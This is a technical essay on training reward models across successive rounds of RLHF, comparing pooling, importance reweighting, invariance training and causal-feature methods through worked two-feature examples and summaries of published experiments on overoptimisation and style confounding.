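A developer could use three successive reward models and another of Hardt's results to estimate the feedback. In the example, the style weight falls by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so the feedback coefficient is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the stable part is 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. This works only if the stable part and the feedback stay the same throughout, and new annotators or instructions could easily change them. The estimate would also need thousands of judgements per round because the changes in the style weight are so small.

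*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which user preferences and model outputs change together. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates and a simulated user picks one, following the Bradley–Terry rule when there are two. The next model trains on the chosen samples, sometimes mixed with reference data from a fixed source. The user's preferences then shift slightly towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

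Without reference data, the system can converge to a state where the model produces only one item and users prefer that item's features. Any item with distinct features can become that item if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and the users' tastes. With enough reference data, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.

Rewards in Wei and colleagues' model lie between −1 and 1. If a one-point difference counts as much as in the standard Bradley–Terry formula, their guarantee requires reference data to make up more than 99.7% of the training set. They note that this bound covers the worst case and that less reference data may be enough in practice.

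A test of the theory used an image generator with ten classes of object. When simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes and training used only their choices, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. When 90% of the training data were real images, all classes stayed near 10% under either preference.

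These runs are better evidence about repeated selection than about changing tastes. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, so about 82% of the initial preference remained after 20 rounds. Aeroplanes would probably have come to dominate the outputs even if tastes had been fixed. The stability with real images is also unsurprising, because aeroplanes would have made up just 19% of the training data even if users had chosen nothing else.

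The loop also has no reward model or KL penalty, so its results carry over to RLHF only by analogy. A fixed reference policy acts much like reference data, because each round's optimal policy is a reweighted version of it. A developer who replaces the reference with the latest policy loses this anchor. Adding responses in other styles to each round's comparisons would let annotators keep seeing alternatives and give the reward model evidence about them, though it would not anchor the policy directly. It is uncertain whether human annotators' tastes drift enough for this to matter, since the style coefficients on LMArena were fairly stable over the few months its analysis covered.

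## Training a reward model on comparisons from several rounds

After the second round, a developer has two sets of comparisons for training the next reward model. The developer can use the newest set alone, pool both sets, give more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's, or look for relations between features and labels that hold in every round.

### Pooling in the two-feature model

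Suppose round 1 consists of pairs from the first policy in the two-feature model, and round 2 of equally many pairs from the best-of-10 policy. Annotators apply the same rule in both rounds, with a direct style effect of 0.30. The apparent effect is 0.30 in round 1 and −0.19 in round 2. The pooled covariance and variance are the averages of those in the two rounds:

Cov(ΔQ, ΔS) = (0 − 0.66)/2 = −0.33 and Var(ΔS) = (2 + 1.34)/2 = 1.67

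apparent effect = 0.3 − 0.33/1.67 ≈ 0.10

This figure lies between the slopes for the two rounds, so it describes neither round. It is closer to the slope for round 1 because responses varied more in style in that round, which gives round 1 more influence on the result.

The problem disappears if the analyst also measures quality:

| How the analyst uses the two rounds | Slope on style, quality left out | Slope on style, quality included |
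|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| Both rounds pooled equally | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Round 1 reweighted to resemble round 2 | −0.19 | 0.30 |
| One slope that is best in both rounds | None exists | 0.30 |

With quality included, pooling also makes the estimate more precise, because style varies more among pairs with the same quality difference. This variance is 1.02 in round 2 and 1.61 in the pooled data. For the same number of pairs, the margin of error is about 20% narrower with pooled data than with round 2 alone. If pooling also doubles the number of pairs, the margin is about 44% narrower.

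Measuring quality doesn't help if the labelling rule changes between rounds. For example, if the weight annotators put on style rises from 0.3 in round 1 to 0.6 in round 2, a regression on the pooled data estimates it at about 0.41, which is wrong for both rounds.

A real reward model takes the text as input instead of two scores. It probably captures some aspects of quality well and others badly, so it falls somewhere between the two columns of the table.

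### Pooling in simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of reusing data from earlier rounds in a four-round simulation. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the gold reward. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating RLHF, and the researchers repeated most of the experiments with eight random seeds.

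They varied three parts of the procedure:

- **Comparisons.** The reward model trained on the newest comparisons only, on all comparisons so far, or on an equal sample from each round that kept the total constant.
- **Reward models.** The policy was optimised against the newest reward model, the average or minimum score of all reward models so far, or a single model made by averaging their parameters.
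- **Starting policy.** Each round started from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from a weighted average of the latest policy and the model it had started from.

Training on all comparisons worked best, most clearly when the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 50 to 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold reward fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' gold reward stayed positive under all three ways of combining comparisons.

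Combining reward models instead of comparisons brought little benefit with the smaller reward models. By the fourth round, taking the average or minimum of the larger models' scores worked almost as well as pooling the comparisons. But this method requires the developer to run every old reward model throughout policy training.

The most reliable starting policy was the original model. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimised again in round 2, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4. Starting from a weighted average gave steady improvement but did not rescue the most severely overoptimised runs. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one.

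Gains became smaller after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Average scores also didn't capture all of the overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards and found that they diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, even in later rounds.

### More data or more varied data

By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the newest one, so its advantage could have come from its size rather than from the variety of policies. The reward model trained on an equal sample from each round did only slightly better than the one trained on the newest comparisons alone, and clearly worse than the one trained on the full pool. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, and only a little from having comparisons from different policies.

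In this simulation, old comparisons were about as useful as new ones, probably because the policy restarted from the original model in each round and so again produced responses like those in the early comparisons during training. A developer who continues from the latest policy may get less from old data. The simulation also did not test four times as many new comparisons against an equally large pool from several rounds. That test would help a developer decide whether to pay for more labels in the current round.

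In Anthropic's controlled experiment, a mixture of data from three stages beat an equally large set from the first stage alone. Together with the previous result, this suggests that a mixture is better than only old data and no worse than only new data, although the two settings were very different.

The simulation is a favourable case for pooling because the gold model's labelling rule never changes. With human annotators, old labels may reflect different instructions or a different team, and pooling would then mix two rules. Wolf and colleagues did not measure style, so their results cannot show whether pooling made the learned reward less dependent on length or formatting.

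In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the source of a reward model's training data while keeping the amount fixed. For each prompt, they used either a pair of responses from the policy about to undergo RLHF or a pair from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. One reward model labeled all the pairs. They then measured each trained model's accuracy on both kinds of pair.

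| Share of training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Replacing a quarter of the policy's pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 points and raised it on the others by 10.2 points. Conversely, making half of the data on-policy achieved 5.3 of the 7.3 points gained with a fully on-policy dataset, and barely lowered accuracy on the other responses. If successive rounds behave similarly, a developer does not need to discard old comparisons to make the reward model accurate on new ones. However, "on-policy" here refers only to the policy before reinforcement learning, and the experiment did not include a second round of labelling.

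The table also shows why a developer should report accuracy separately for each source. The model trained only on UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy on that dataset and the lowest on the responses it would have to score. In these experiments, reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

Besides ranking a policy's likely responses accurately, a reward model needs to give them clearly different scores. If the scores are nearly equal, the training algorithm gets almost no signal, even when every pair is ranked correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward among the policy's responses. If V falls to an eighth of its value, the bound doubles. They also built a perfectly accurate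 reward model with low variance, and it improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate ones.

The variance of the reward matters between rounds because it depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model trained on round 1 may separate good answers from bad ones but barely distinguish among the good answers in round 2. High variance is not always a good sign, because it can come from style. In the two-feature model, the reward Q + S has twice the variance of Q among the first policy's responses, and all of the extra variance is due to style.

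### Reweighting old comparisons

Importance weighting makes old comparisons stand in for new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies it to the reward model's loss by multiplying the loss on each comparison by

w = π_new(y₁ | x) · π_new(y₂ | x) / (π_old(y₁ | x) · π_old(y₂ | x))

Importance weighting counts a pair three times as much if the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to produce it. The full ratio also includes the probability of the prompt and the probability of the label given the two responses, but these cancel if the prompts and the labelling rule are the same for both policies. Importance weighting therefore corrects for a change in policy, but not for a change in the annotators' labelling rule.

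Reweighting the comparisons also does not remove confounding. If the round 1 pairs in the two-feature model are given the right weights for the best-of-10 policy, the slope on style alone becomes −0.19, the same as in real round 2 data. The reward model trained on the weighted pairs predicts labels on the new responses as well as its form allows, but its style coefficient may still reflect the correlation between style and quality.

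The main practical difficulty is variance, because a few comparisons can receive most of the weight. Best-of-10 sampling can make a response up to 10 times as likely, so a pair can have a weight of up to 100. A common measure of the effective number of comparisons is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

By this measure, 10,000 comparisons from the first policy count as only about 360 for judging the best-of-10 policy, which is just 1.4 nats away. The policies in Wolf and colleagues' simulation moved tens or hundreds of nats, so exact weights would leave almost no usable data.

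With unlimited comparisons, the off-policy method's weighted reward model provably approaches the best one available for the new policy. For a finite dataset, the bound on its error is proportional to the largest possible weight. In the language model experiments, flattening the weights reduced the variance but introduced some bias. This flattening replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new policy, then raised the ratio to the power 0.001.

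These settings make the weights nearly equal. The mixture caps the ratio, so after flattening, no comparison counts even 1% more than it would without weighting. A pair that the new policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce still has a weight of about 0.9.

Even so, the full method improved the results. In tests on summarising posts, an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as both the source of labels and the judge. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against reference summaries, averaged over three random seeds, rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with two reweighted reward models after the original one. On chatbot data, the gain was about three points for each of two models. None of these runs used new labels or new pairs, and the method added about 19% to the training time.

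An ablation with a single seed helps to locate the source of the gain:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard proximal policy optimisation | 59.6% |
| Also resetting the network that predicts future reward | 60.0% |
| Also moving the KL reference to the latest policy, with the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweighted reward models | 71.7% |

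Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with one reweighted reward model. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method, so moving the reference does more than let the policy move further. But the evidence for the weights is weak. When the researchers raised the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights far more unequal, win rates stayed between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend. The reported ablations also lack the natural control, a reward model retrained with equal weights. This control matters because a second model with slightly different errors might help by itself.

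Importance weighting is more promising when the developer already has some new comparisons. Let sₖ be the share of pairs from round k. For pairs in which both responses come from the same policy, the correct weight for the pooled data is

w = π_new(y₁ | x) · π_new(y₂ | x) / Σₖ sₖ · πₖ(y₁ | x) · πₖ(y₂ | x)

The denominator of each weight includes the newest policy, so no weight can exceed 1 divided by that policy's share of the data. If new pairs make up 10% of the data, the limit is 10. The effective number of comparisons is at least the number of new pairs, so by this measure the developer loses nothing by keeping the old ones. Calculating the weights requires the probability of every response under every policy that contributed data, so the developer must keep the old versions of the model.

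*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) takes a related approach that does not require knowing the next policy. It trains the reward model to minimise its loss under the worst reweighting of the comparisons within a chosen distance of the original data. This may protect against an unexpected change in how style and quality are related. But reweighting cannot create a combination of features that no comparison contains, and the worst case may give extra weight to mislabelled comparisons.

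### Comparing versions without new labels

A cheaper way to keep the reward model up to date is to pair a response from the new policy with one from the old and assume that the new one is better. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* uses such pairs as part of its reward model's training data. The two-policy formula shows a limitation of this idea. When a Bradley–Terry model learns to tell which response is new, the score that fits best is

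log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))

If the new policy is the exact optimum under a KL penalty, this score equals the old reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. In the two-feature model, a developer who trained the policy on Q + S would recover Q + S instead of Q + 0.3S.

In practice, training is not exact, and the method did improve its reward model. The average score on RewardBench, a test of reward model accuracy, rose from 84.7 to 87.0. The reasoning category accounts for all of this gain, rising from 86.4 to 95.7, because the changes in the other three categories cancelled out. The researchers attribute this to the policy's strength in reasoning, which made its newer answers more likely to be better. Assuming that newer answers are better seems riskier where training mainly changes style than where it improves correctness.

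The comparisons between versions also helped the final policy, which scored 6.3 and 3.5 points lower on two chat benchmarks without them. This does not show that the comparisons corrected errors in what the first reward model rewarded.

### Relations that hold in every round

Invariance training treats differences between rounds as information. If a relation between a feature and the label changes from one environment to another, the method treats it as unreliable. The best-known version is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 and which *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes as an optimisation problem with two levels. With rounds as the environments, it looks for a representation Φ of the responses and a predictor h that

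minimise Σₑ Lₑ(h ∘ Φ), provided that h has the lowest possible loss on Φ in every round e

Here Lₑ is the loss in round e, and h ∘ Φ means applying h to the features in Φ. Pooled training minimises the same sum without the condition, which allows a compromise such as the slope of 0.10.

In the two-feature model, style alone fails the condition because its slope is 0.30 in round 1 and −0.19 in round 2. Quality alone also fails because its slope falls from 1 to 0.85 in round 2, when it includes part of the effect of style. Only a model with both features gets the right weights in each round, 1 for quality and 0.3 for style. Invariance training would therefore remove the misleading correlation but keep the annotators' preference for style. A developer who does not want to reward style at all would need another method.

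The faulty reward Q + S also satisfies the condition, since its slope is 0.65 in both rounds. The slope stays the same because exact optimisation changes the probability of a response only through its reward, so among responses to a prompt with the same reward, the mix of other features does not change. If the labelling rule is fixed, the relation between the old reward and the label therefore holds in the next round, however biased that reward is. The full objective still favours the correct weights because they predict labels better. But if the reward model cannot represent quality separately, the old reward may be the best predictor that satisfies the condition.

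Rounds make good environments only if the correlation between style and quality differs between them. Suppose every round comes from a policy like best-of-10, with the same correlation of −0.49. Style alone then has a slope of −0.19 in every round, so it passes the test no matter how many such rounds the developer adds. Annotator bias can also be constant across rounds. If annotators always overlook well-hidden errors, their approval of those errors is an invariant relation.

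A change in the labelling rule can lead to an even worse result. Suppose both rounds use the first policy, but errors become harder to see in the second, so the weight on quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while the weight on style stays at 0.3. Only style then has the same slope in both rounds, so the method, applied literally, would keep style and discard quality.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes simpler variants, including V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments. This is a problem when the environments are successive rounds, because near ties become more common as policies improve. Even a perfect reward model has a higher loss on near ties, so V-REx would penalise it for a difference unrelated to its accuracy. The paper uses different wordings of the same request as environments, and notes that rewards may be more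 reliable in some contexts than others.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested invariance training on successive rounds of human comparisons. The nearest published experiment is in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), whose method, DIAL, uses labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled responses from another. One part of the model learns to tell the two sources apart, while the representation learns to make them indistinguishable. The reward model also learns to predict the available labels.

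In one test, Wu and Choudhury took labelled data from a fixed set of older comparisons and unlabelled data from the current policy. After each pass of policy training, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. The task was to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, so they could check the outcome against known answers. Over three random seeds, the policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts.

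The result is encouraging, but DIAL has a different aim from invariant risk minimisation. It makes the features of old and new responses similar in distribution, whereas invariant risk minimisation requires the relation between features and labels to stay the same. If a new policy writes better responses, quality is one of the features that differ. In the two-feature model with the reward Q + S and β = 1, average quality and average style both rise by one unit. The only linear scores with the same distribution under both policies are multiples of Q − S, so complete alignment would discard the improvement the developer wants to measure. DIAL balances alignment against accuracy on the old labels, which should prevent this extreme. The researchers acknowledge that the model could also match the two sources in a misleading way.

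To compare pooling, reweighting and invariance training, a developer could train a reward model with each method on rounds 1 to 3, then measure its accuracy on human labels from round 4, the newest round. The developer could also test the models on edited pairs from each round to see whether each method recovers the direct style effect, which accuracy on ordinary pairs does not measure.

### Separating causal features within one dataset

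Some methods are designed to remove misleading features without using rounds. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. The score depends only on the part meant to contain the causes of preference. A second predictor learns to predict the label from the other part, and training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. Another loss trains the two parts together to retain the information in the original representation.

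The researchers tested this model, CausalRM, with a planted style feature. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Training and testing with the phrase lowered a standard reward model's average accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data by 11.4 points, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. CausalRM also did better on average than the alternatives when trained on one dataset and tested on others, with 62.3% accuracy on dialogue against 60.7% for the next best model.

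The planted phrase is a simple example of a changed correlation because it predicts the label in training but not in testing, and it never influences the original judgement. Data from successive rounds is harder to handle because annotators may like a style and also see it more often in good answers. Removing everything related to style would then remove a real preference along with the misleading correlation. Yang and colleagues did not test shifts between policies from successive rounds.

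It is also unclear why the method ignores the phrase. When only one answer in a training pair contains it, that answer is preferred 94% of the time, so the labels don't show that the phrase is irrelevant. The objective rewards the causal part for predicting labels and penalises the other part for doing so, which could push the phrase into the causal part. A penalty on how much information the causal part carries may keep the phrase out, but that penalty cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a real cause. Comparisons in which the phrase varies independently of quality could make that distinction possible.
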